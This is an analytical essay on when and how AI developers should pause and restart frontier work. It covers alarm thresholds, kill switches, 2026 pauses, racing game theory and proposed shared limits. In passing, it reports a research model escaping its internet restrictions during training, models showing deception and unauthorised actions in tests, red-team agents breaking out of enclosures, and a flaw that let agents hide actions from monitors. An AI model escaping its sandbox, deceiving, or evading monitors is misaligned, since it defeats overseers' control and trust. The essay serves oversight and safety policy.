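Suppose a developer's monitors raise 120 serious alarms in a year, and 110 of them are false. Nine of the ten real alarms each come from a fault in a single run, which would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe if it continued. The tenth comes from a hole in a network that every run shares, and the chance of a catastrophe of that size is 1 in 100.

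When an alarm sounds, nobody knows which kind it is. The average chance of catastrophe is

(0.01 + 9 × 0.0001)/120

or about 0.009 per cent. That is far below the 0.4 per cent threshold for a $2 billion pause that halves the risk, and 120 two-week pauses wouldn't fit into a year anyway. But if stopping one run for a day costs $1 million, the stop is a bargain. The expected loss is $91 million per alarm, so the stop has to remove only slightly more than 1 per cent of the danger to pay for itself.

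During that day, reviewers find the nine faulty runs and end them permanently, which averts $900 million of expected loss. They also identify two alarms that might come from a shared fault. One is real and the other is false, so the chance of catastrophe for each is now 0.5 per cent, just above the threshold. The developer pauses all training for two weeks after each one. Together, the pauses cost $4 billion and avert $5 billion of expected loss, because they halve a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 trillion.

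| Rule | Cost per year | Expected loss averted |
|---|---|---|
| **Two-week pause at every alarm** | $240 billion, if it were possible | At most $10.9 billion |
| **One-day stop of the affected run only** | $0.12 billion | $0.9 billion |
| **One-day stop, then a two-week pause if review supports it** | $4.12 billion | $5.9 billion |

The 110 needless short stops cost $110 million in total, while the one needless long pause costs $2 billion. Most of the effort against false alarms should therefore go into the review. If the review let through three false alarms with the real one, the chance of catastrophe for each alarm would be 0.25 per cent, too low to justify a long pause. Long pauses are worthwhile only if the reviewers let through at most three false alarms for every two real ones.

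OpenAI estimates that monitoring also adds roughly 20 per cent to computing costs. For work that uses $1 billion of computing a year, that is $200 million, more than the cost of all the needless short stops. The two-stage rule still comes out about $1.6 billion ahead.

Alarm fatigue could cost more than either. If it led staff to dismiss a fifth of the real alarms, the developer would lose about $780 million a year in expected value, seven times the direct cost of the needless short stops. Preventing that would justify spending a lot on more precise monitors, even if the stops themselves cost almost nothing.

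### The half-hour rule in practice

OpenAI's August 2026 rule fits the first of these stages. Staff have 30 minutes to disprove a serious alert, or they must pause the affected activity. Because the rule stops only one activity, its threshold can be very low.

A month later, stopping a run took far longer. On 20 September, a research model found a gap in its internet restrictions during training and reached an outside chatbot. The monitors noticed, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Staff expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't. OpenAI described "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

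Detection and the first human check had both worked. The weak point was the step from acknowledging an alert to stopping the system, which each person could assume was the job of someone else or of a machine. If pausing is to be the default, the system needs a mechanism that pauses it when nobody acts.

OpenAI has since built part of one. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds. Each research job has an identity number, which the software that runs the model checks before producing any output. Once Control Room has ended a job, the software rejects its requests, so the cutoff works even if the job doesn't respond to an order to stop. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that if Control Room breaks down, all research jobs lose access to model output. A fault in the safety system therefore causes a false alarm across the whole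 company, which is disruptive but better than leaving every run without an off switch.

The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a program has decided to stop the job. In September that decision took hours, so a faster switch alone would not have helped. By November OpenAI had automated the decision for one case. Work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). That is a sensible place to start because training now takes place offline, which makes an internet connection a fairly clear sign of trouble.

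Customers face false alarms too. OpenAI released Astra with a monitor that can interrupt a task, and warned that the monitor would sometimes stop legitimate work, especially when an agent runs for a long time. ChatGPT users may then be able to review the action and continue. This makes a false alarm only a minor disruption, but it also lets an impatient customer dismiss a real alarm.

OpenAI hasn't published how often it uses Control Room or how many of those stops were false alarms, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. Without these counts, outsiders can't repeat the calculation above with real numbers. Publishing yearly totals of alarms, stops and false alarms, along with the time each decision took, would make it much easier to judge whether the threshold is reasonable, while revealing little about how to attack the system.

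### The pauses of 2026

Both companies also took longer and broader pauses in 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the August pause as the first time OpenAI had stopped any part of its development over safety.

| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped | Duration | Restart condition | Disclosed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, July** | Break-in at Hugging Face | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use internet tools | Varied by job | Review of each job under new controls | "Great cost and delays" for the summer's security work, no figure |
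| **OpenAI, summer** | The break-in, then early evidence about Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger test environments and wider monitoring | Included above |
| **OpenAI, until 28 August** | The same | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Start date not given | New safety and security requirements in place | Included above |
| **OpenAI, from 7 August** | Possible Critical cyber capability | Internal work on Astra under weaker controls | Varied, much of it still on hold on 18 August | Move to an environment that meets the stricter controls | Included above |
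| **Anthropic, summer** | Security and alignment problems in tests and training | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Unclear | No figure |
| **OpenAI, 20 September** | A research model reached the internet | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | 11 days | Attacks on its own defences, then repairs | "Competitive cost", no figure |
| **OpenAI, late September** | Deception and unauthorised actions in tests | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | None, though OpenAI hopes to train new models from the same base | None |
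| **Anthropic, November** | No particular incident | First stage of training for its latest model | At least six weeks | Unclear | "Substantial", no figure |

Neither company gave a figure for what any of these pauses cost. When OpenAI called for common safety standards on 30 November, it again mentioned the competitive disadvantage from its September pause, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026). The companies presumably know roughly what they lost. Publishing even a range would help regulators estimate C and let outsiders check a later claim that a pause was too expensive.

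The triggers aren't entirely clear either. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI stressed its August measures were more than a reaction to the break-in. That may well be true, but outsiders still can't tell whether the break-in alone, or the evidence about Astra alone, would have been enough to prompt them.

OpenAI restarted its work in stages. It gave safety and alignment research priority in the move to secure environments, ran smaller training runs before the largest one, and kept some experimental runs on hold after that. This order makes sense because the work most likely to make the rest safer resumed first.

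In its post of 18 November, OpenAI presented pauses as a normal part of its work. Teams of its strongest models now continually try to break out of the training environment. OpenAI accepts that its stricter requirements slow its releases.

### Why silence isn't enough to restart

A paused model sets off no alarms, so the absence of alarms during a pause is almost no evidence that restarting is safe.

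Even a fresh test that finds nothing may not be enough to justify restarting. In the earlier example, an alarm raised the probability of catastrophe from 1 to 8.3 per cent, or odds of 1 to 11. A clean result from an equally good test divides those odds by 9, which gives 1 to 99. The probability is then back at 1 per cent, where it was before the alarm and still above the 0.4 per cent threshold. The developer needs a second clean result to bring it down to 0.11 per cent, and the tests must not share blind spots.

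A repair can lower the probability faster than more tests if it fixes the cause. If staff only block the website a model reached, the model may find another. Staff need to know how the model got out and whether other runs have the same gap.

Setting the level that ends a pause below the level that starts it also helps the developer avoid repeatedly stopping and restarting the system. If both levels are 0.4 per cent and the estimate drifts between 0.39 and 0.41, the developer will keep switching, and each change costs money. It could avoid this by restarting only when the estimate is below 0.3 per cent.

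The gap between the probabilities for pausing and restarting shouldn't be too wide, though. Once researchers have run out of useful work to do, waiting for the probability to fall to 0.01 per cent could be very wasteful. The developer then has to choose between restarting, changing the design and giving up the project. So the restart condition should require much better evidence than the alarm did, but not necessarily a far lower probability.

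### What a safety case must show

OpenAI's early guidelines for safety cases cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of incidents. Every research job that uses agents must already be linked to an approved safety case, according to Raj.

A safety case for restarting after an alarm has to explain what went wrong and give evidence that the repair works against a determined attack. It should also estimate the remaining danger and state what would stop the work again. Listing the safeguards is not enough, because the case has to show why they make restarting safe enough.

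thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes an examination of OpenAI's models by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception. Apollo will assess whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

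The strength of the third claim as evidence depends largely on the last claim. Suppose a model that meant to evade its developers would already have tried once. If monitors catch 90 per cent of attempts, a clean record cuts the odds that the model is dangerous in this way by a factor of 10. If they catch only half, a clean record just halves the odds. A developer should therefore test its monitors before it relies on a clean record.

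OpenAI's restart on 1 October partly met this standard. Its own agents attacked the research environment and escaped from their enclosures, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company reported no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is much better evidence than 11 days of waiting, but it doesn't show whether a stronger model could find a route that takes more effort.

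Outsiders had little chance to check. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had described weaknesses they found in an earlier pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs.

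The new outside assessments could narrow this gap. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask for confidential material to be removed, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. thezvi welcomes the scheme but objects that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Timing matters as much as access for a restart decision, because a report that arrives after four months can improve the next safety case but can't prevent a mistaken restart before then.

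### Pauses that end too early

A two-week pause costing $2 billion works out to about $143 million a day. Everyone in the company can see that cost growing, but they can't see the danger the pause reduces. Managers will be tempted to accept a weaker safety case on day 12 than they would have on day 1, particularly if a rival has just released something.

They may also have the power to do it. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject those recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. Leaders can weigh costs that a safety team might ignore, but they are also responsible for the company's revenue. If they reject a recommendation, they should at least have to show the board their written reasons before work resumes.

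Companies can also misjudge their own need to pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed pauses of its own. Nothing suggests that it was insincere, but a developer's confidence in its safeguards is a poor substitute for testing them.

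The best protection is to write the restart condition before the pause begins, when nobody yet knows how inconvenient that condition will be. The developer can't foresee every fault, but it can decide in advance who must approve a restart, what kind of test the repair has to pass, and who outside the company will see the results. If it later wants to relax the condition, it should have to explain what it has learned that justifies the change, which would make it much harder to present impatience as new evidence.

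### Pauses that never end

The opposite worry is that a pause might last for decades. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, argued in 2023 that governments might turn a temporary halt into a lasting ban. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date.

He pointed to Germany, which shut down some of its nuclear power stations for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and later abandoned nuclear power. He thought a pause on AI could also become permanent, because nobody knows how to prove that a system is safe, especially one that might hide its intentions. A long pause would also create an overhang, so capabilities would jump suddenly when it ended, and governments might extend the pause because they feared that jump.

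Barnett also thought a pause would do more harm the longer it lasted. The benefits of extra safety research would shrink as the pause went on, while people waited longer for cures and prosperity. And because training gets cheaper every year, a lasting worldwide ban might eventually require the surveillance of a police state. He accepted that even this would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he didn't think the evidence for one was strong enough.

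We can add his worry to the formula. Ten years contain about 260 two-week periods, so at the same rate a ten-year delay would cost $520 billion. If a two-week pause had a 1 per cent chance of turning into one, its expected cost would rise from $2 billion to about $7.2 billion, and p* from 0.4 to 1.4 per cent. At a 10 per cent chance, p* would be almost 11 per cent. (This ignores any danger that the extra years might remove, which would lower the threshold again.)

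One reply is that these chances are far too high for a pause by a single company. The 2026 pauses whose length is known lasted between 11 days and several weeks, and the companies had strong commercial reasons to end them. Barnett's estimate was about laws and society as a whole, so it should matter a great deal in deciding on a worldwide ban but hardly at all when a developer is deciding whether to stop one training run.

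History is also more mixed than the German case suggests, as Barnett noted. In 1974 scientists agreed to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. At a conference the next year they replaced the moratorium with safety rules that demanded stricter containment for riskier experiments. The United States stopped funding certain experiments on dangerous viruses in 2014 and lifted that pause three years later, once it had a process for reviewing them. Both pauses ended after scientists or officials had worked out conditions under which the research could continue. The ban on nuclear tests above ground has lasted since 1963, but few people would call it a failure for that reason.

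Barnett's point about proof is harder to answer. If the restart condition is proof of safety, the pause probably won't end. A limit on the probability of catastrophe, such as 0.3 per cent, could be met, but a developer whose model may be hiding its intentions might fail to meet it for years. In that case the danger is too high to continue with that model, and it may be better to build one that is easier to monitor.

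An expiry date would prevent a pause from continuing just because nobody had ended it, but a company could do nothing and wait for the date to pass. One compromise is to allow only small-scale work under strict controls after that date. Full-scale training would still need an approved safety case, and anyone who wanted to prolong the complete stop would have to show that more time would reduce the danger enough to justify the delay.

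## Rivals and keeping to the threshold

OpenAI has paused training and testing of its most capable models without knowing whether other companies held themselves to comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. Most of the calculations so far leave out other companies. If rivals carry on, a pause may remove much less of the danger, and the company that pauses may lose more.

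### How rivals change the threshold

Some dangers don't depend on what rivals do. If one company's agent is trying to break into a hospital's computers, stopping the agent removes that danger whatever other companies are doing, so p* stays at 0.4 per cent in the running case.

Rivals matter when the danger comes from reaching a new level of capability, because another company may get there instead. Suppose the first company to build a certain system has a probability p of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and our developer is about to be first. A two-week pause would halve its own risk, but there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival would then finish first, at the original risk. The pause helps only in the other 10 per cent of cases, so its effectiveness falls from 0.5 to 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. The threshold becomes

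2/(0.05 × 1,000) = 0.04

or 4 per cent, ten times what it was.

If the rival is more careless than the developer, pausing can increase the danger. The last column of the table shows how much riskier the rival's system must be for this to happen.

| Chance that a rival finishes first | Effectiveness of the pause | p* | Pause backfires if the rival's risk is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 0.4% | Never |
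| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% | 50% |
| 80% | 0.1 | 2% | 13% |
| 90% | 0.05 | 4% | 6% |

In the bottom row, a rival only slightly more dangerous than the developer cancels the whole benefit. People who want careful companies to stay ahead rely on this argument. It works only for a company that really is more careful than its rivals, and most companies probably believe that about themselves.

Which row applies depends on how the length of the pause compares with the developer's lead. A company two months ahead can stop for two weeks and still finish first. Amodei estimates in WPXI that Chinese models usually trail American ones by no more than six to 12 months. A six-week pause by every American company would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

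Rivals can also lower the cost of a pause to society while raising it for the company. Most of the $2 billion in the running case was the loss to customers who had to wait for a better model. If rivals could serve half of those customers just as well, the cost to society would fall to about $1.2 billion, and the threshold would fall from 4 per cent to 2.3 per cent. But the company might lose those customers for good, which gives it more reason to fear a pause.

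### A race between two states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to examine when countries would choose to pause. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

In the model, two states compete to build superintelligence, and each chooses to race or to pause. A state that pauses keeps working, but more slowly and safely, and may still win. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the system, while one that wins after pausing has no such risk.

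A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing. A catastrophe gives both states a payoff of −C, so C measures how bad losing control would be compared with how good winning would be. The model also includes technological uncertainty, which reduces how much a head start or extra speed affects who wins.

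Suppose the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale). If both race or both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82 per cent. The table gives a state's expected payoffs, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| | C = 1 | C = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both pause** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **It races, its rival pauses** | 0.57 | 0.08 |
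| **It pauses, its rival races** | 0.06 | −0.43 |
| **Both race** | 0.28 | −0.33 |

When C is 1, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better for each state whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 0.28 instead of the 0.50 they could have had. When C is 5, each state does best by copying its rival, so once both are pausing or both are racing, neither gains by switching alone.

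When C is above about 1.6, each of two evenly matched states prefers to pause if the other does. Above about 8.9, each prefers to pause even if the other races. A smaller prize or more uncertainty makes pausing easier by lowering both thresholds. Reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers them to about 0.8 and 5.9, while keeping W at 1 and doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2.

When one state is ahead, the two have different thresholds, and Roussel and colleagues find four possible "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, they may both race or both pause, depending on what each expects the other to do. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the state behind races because the leader's caution gives it a chance. The table shows which values of C lead to each world when the winner takes everything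 and uncertainty is low.

| Leader's chance of winning if both do the same | Preemption | Subversion | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | Never | 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |

Most people would probably say that human extinction is far more than nine times as bad as winning the race is good. If governments agreed, and accepted the other assumptions, each would pause whatever its rival did. Roussel and colleagues think governments don't yet see the danger that way, but cite expert warnings, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as evidence that the perceived harm is growing.

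This result depends heavily on the 15 per cent risk, which did not come from any survey. The paper notes that median forecasts of extinction are often around 5 per cent, that between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers in a large survey saw at least a 10 per cent chance of similarly grave outcomes, and that an older survey gave a 31 per cent chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes. It uses 15 per cent as a reasonable figure in between. If racing carried a risk of only 1.5 per cent but gave the same advantage in speed, the thresholds for evenly matched states would rise from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 25 and 113, so a government that doubts the danger could rationally race.

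An older model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), is more pessimistic. Teams choose how much safety to give up for speed, and they take more risks when they know too much about each other's progress. Roussel and colleagues explain that it contains only the equivalents of Preemption and Safe Harmony. Their own model adds the other two worlds by having states choose between racing and pausing, and by allowing a catastrophe to be much worse than losing the race. The second assumption seems right for extinction, since a country that loses a race still exists. But their model has only two players, who choose once, and the race ends as soon as one of them succeeds. They expect that more players would make a pause harder to sustain.

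### One optimist is enough

A pause can also fail when every company wants to do the right thing. Suppose five companies should all pause, and each has a 90 per cent chance of realising it. If their judgments are independent, the chance that all five pause is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one does not. With ten companies, that chance rises to 65 per cent.

Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member in effect decides for everyone. They propose that members give weight to what the others think, for example by following a majority vote. Under majority rule, the five companies would go on only if at least three of them were wrong, a 0.9 per cent probability.

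Even without a vote, a company that finds it is the only one in favour of going on should doubt its own judgment. Suppose each of the five companies independently judges correctly 90 per cent of the time, whichever answer is correct, and that pausing and going on were equally likely to be right at the start. If four companies favour a pause and one doesn't, the odds are 729 to 1 that pausing is right. The real odds would be much lower, because the companies use similar tests and face similar commercial pressure, so they may all make the same mistake. Voting doesn't help much against shared mistakes either.

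The curse also applies to precautions that one party can impose on everyone. Suppose any of five governments could press the Compute Pause Button described earlier, and each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it necessary. The chance of an unnecessary worldwide pause would be 41 per cent. A sensible arrangement might let any one government pause the largest training runs for a few days but require a majority to extend the pause. A company that pauses only its own work doesn't need anyone's permission, because it isn't forcing any mistake on the others.

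### What a company has to lose

Even without rivals, a company that counts only its own losses sets p* too high, as an earlier example showed, and the gap widens with the size of the catastrophe. Suppose a company that can lose at most its own value of $1 trillion risks a catastrophe that would cost society $100 trillion, and a $2 billion pause would halve the risk. The company's threshold is 0.4 per cent, while society's is 0.004 per cent. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent, the pause would avert $50 billion of expected loss for society but only $0.5 billion for the company, which is less than the pause would cost, so the company would not pause.

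The people in charge would also die in an extinction, but this narrows the gap only slightly. If the company has 5,000 staff and values each of their lives at $10 million, their lives add only $50 billion to its $1 trillion.

Legal liability can close the gap for disasters the company is able to pay for. If the company expected to pay in full for the $21 billion cyberattack in the earlier example, it would face the same loss as society. If victims could trace only one such attack in four to its source, the company's expected payment would be a quarter of the loss and its threshold would be four times too high. Liability would not help with a $100 trillion catastrophe, because a court could take only the $1 trillion the company was going to lose anyway, or with an extinction, because there would be no court.

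Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI regulation. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (quoted earlier as thezvi) agrees that liability is vital but argues that it isn't enough by itself. A clear pause trigger would make such liability easier to apply, because a court could ask whether the company had followed it.

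Compulsory insurance would make a company pay for some of the risk before anything went wrong. With a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, a policy that paid out $100 billion would cost at least $1 billion. If the insurer checked the company's safeguards and halved the premium after a successful pause, the company would save $500 million, a quarter of the pause's $2 billion cost. For the saving to cover the whole cost, the policy would have to pay out $400 billion, which is probably more than insurers could offer. American law has long required nuclear power companies to carry insurance and share the cost of a large accident, but it also caps the total they have to pay.

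Outside assessors can help with the largest losses because they don't have to wait for a disaster. They could estimate p themselves and use society's loss in place of the company's. But advice alone won't change the company's incentives, so somebody must have the authority to act on it. Amodei's proposed law would let the authorities block a release that poses unacceptable risks, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

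Assessors also need access, and Mowshowitz says Anthropic and OpenAI have both given their evaluators less of it than they promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. He also worries that a company could write a risk report that satisfies the law without revealing much. Both problems could get better or worse depending on who pays and chooses the assessors, which is a good reason for a regulator to license assessors.

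### Promises and conduct

A company that sets a sensible threshold still has to keep to it when a rival is about to overtake. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the review quoted at the start, graded 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could fix much of the weakness with practices already in use elsewhere in the industry.

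Most companies used phrases such as "may consider", which left pausing optional, and didn't make clear who had the final say. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Several measured their risk against that of competitors, which lets standards fall across the industry. If each new model may be 10 per cent riskier than the riskiest one already on sale, the permitted risk roughly doubles after seven models without anyone having approved a doubling.

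So far, the law adds little pressure on developers to keep their promises to pause. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published policy, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a pause would cost a company $2 billion, the maximum fine for one violation would be a two-thousandth of that cost.

Anthropic had the highest score in the review, but in February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Transformer, an AI policy publication, headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary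 pauses*.

The formula partly supports Anthropic's condition that it have a significant lead before it pauses. A pause stays mostly effective when the company has a long lead, and p* can be ten times higher when it doesn't. But if the leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart, a pledge with this condition may almost never apply. If every company adopted the same condition, none would have to stop when they were level with each other, which is when the game theory predicts the most reckless racing. The condition also makes no sense for dangers confined to a company's own test environments, because rivals don't affect the benefit of stopping there.

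OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar exception that allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). If three companies have a clause like this, one high-risk release without safeguards could allow all of them to relax theirs.

Both companies behaved better in 2026 than these exceptions would suggest, pausing some work without waiting for their rivals. Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost a large part of its several-month lead as a result.

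Such sacrifices are hard to verify, though. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for the training run it postponed in November, or will see the run begin. In October, the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in a document for investors, where it also warned that safety measures could slow it down against competitors. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November.

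Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, WPXI reported, although index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons. If investors tolerate such delays, companies have exaggerated at least one of the drawbacks of pausing.

Other companies did not necessarily slow down when a rival did. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the two companies in August, when OpenAI announced its two-week pause. Eight days earlier, Meta had released the weights of its Muse Glimmer model, the Hindustan Times reported, and published weights cannot be taken back. But in September Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed another Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. By mid-November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all recently released new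 models. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* listed these releases alongside warnings that progress was dangerously fast.

### Agreeing on a common limit

A shared threshold would deal with the problem, because rivals who stop together can't overtake one another. It would also cost more. If five companies each lose $2 billion and customers have nowhere else to go, the pause costs $10 billion. But if it halves the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, p* is 2 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for a company that pauses alone and will probably be overtaken. At a probability of 3 per cent, only the joint pause is worthwhile.

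OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), writing on OpenAI's behalf, asked governments to set "shared safety bars" and called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. He wrote that safety should come first if developers can't meet those bars without slowing down. Neither document specifies where the bars should be.

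In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a way to measure one. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower number means a better model. A log-perplexity of 0.99, roughly GPT-3.5's score on OpenAI's test, means the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 37 per cent on (geometric) average. At 0.7, that probability is about 50 per cent.

According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on this metric, and OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further major capabilities between 0.68 and 0.7. He proposed that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a definite milestone in their ability to monitor AI. One such milestone would be a successor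 to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

This proposal includes both a measurable level and a restart condition, which most company promises lack. It also sets the limit before the point of danger, as a trigger should. But companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models have a total prediction loss of 120 on the same passage. If one company's system splits the passage into 150 tokens and the other's into 200, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.6. With a limit of 0.7, only the second company would have to stop. Davidmanheim (2026) says in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that this difference would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than OpenAI's.

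Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve that problem, as long as everyone used the same secret test passages. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them. A harder problem, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that letting a model reason at length before answering makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became much more dangerous.

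OpenAI published its latest proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want shared standards to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could change as safety methods improve. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models crossed each capability threshold. The proposal gives no figure for the first threshold, and InfoCom notes that it does not say who would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

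On the same day, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One would stop companies from training or releasing models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety had improved to match. Another would make companies wait, for 60 to 90 days according to Asianet Newsable, before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. Anthropic has started with a voluntary wait of 14 days. A waiting period is easier to check than a probability. However, Anthropic exempts safety work from its wait, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what counts as safety work.

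Some critics don't want AI companies to design these limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for a slowdown. A leader can gain from rules that keep everyone in their current positions. Others say the proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A permanent ban would need a much stronger justification than a pause, because it would give up every benefit superintelligence might bring.

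### Pausing alone

Until there is a shared limit, each company has to decide whether to stop alone. People who worry about AI argued over this in November 2026, after the blogger Scott Alexander criticised a strategy he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Alexander supports a global pause. If a pause fails, he would prefer the more careful companies to build powerful AI early, use their lead to make it safe, and release it just before less careful companies catch up.

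In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) also opposes stopping alone. He argues that safety takes money and time, so only companies with a lead and some market power can do much safety work. If they stopped, the companies behind them would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent of it.

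Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander's plan has the same practical effect as openly racing for dominance, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good side build dangerous AI as fast as they can. The plan also relies on the leader to stop at the right moment, when its rivals are close behind and it has the most to lose by stopping. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, so a lead may give less time than it appears to.

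Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that the burden of proof is on people who keep helping to build something that might kill everyone, and that they need a very good reason not to stop. He also argues that people who leave AI companies and sound the alarm do have an effect.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a more limited version of the unilateral pause. A company would stop its frontier training and announce the pause, but would resume if the others didn't follow. In the meantime, its researchers would move to safety work and products. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition that suits everybody.

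In the running case, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the other four companies join in, which would raise the effectiveness of the pause from 0.05 to 0.5 and its total cost from $2 billion to $10 billion. The average effectiveness is then 0.095 and the average cost $2.8 billion, so p* falls from 4 to 2.9 per cent. If the chance is 50 per cent, p* falls to 2.2 per cent. Even a small chance of setting an example therefore lowers the threshold, though in this case not to anywhere near 0.4 per cent.

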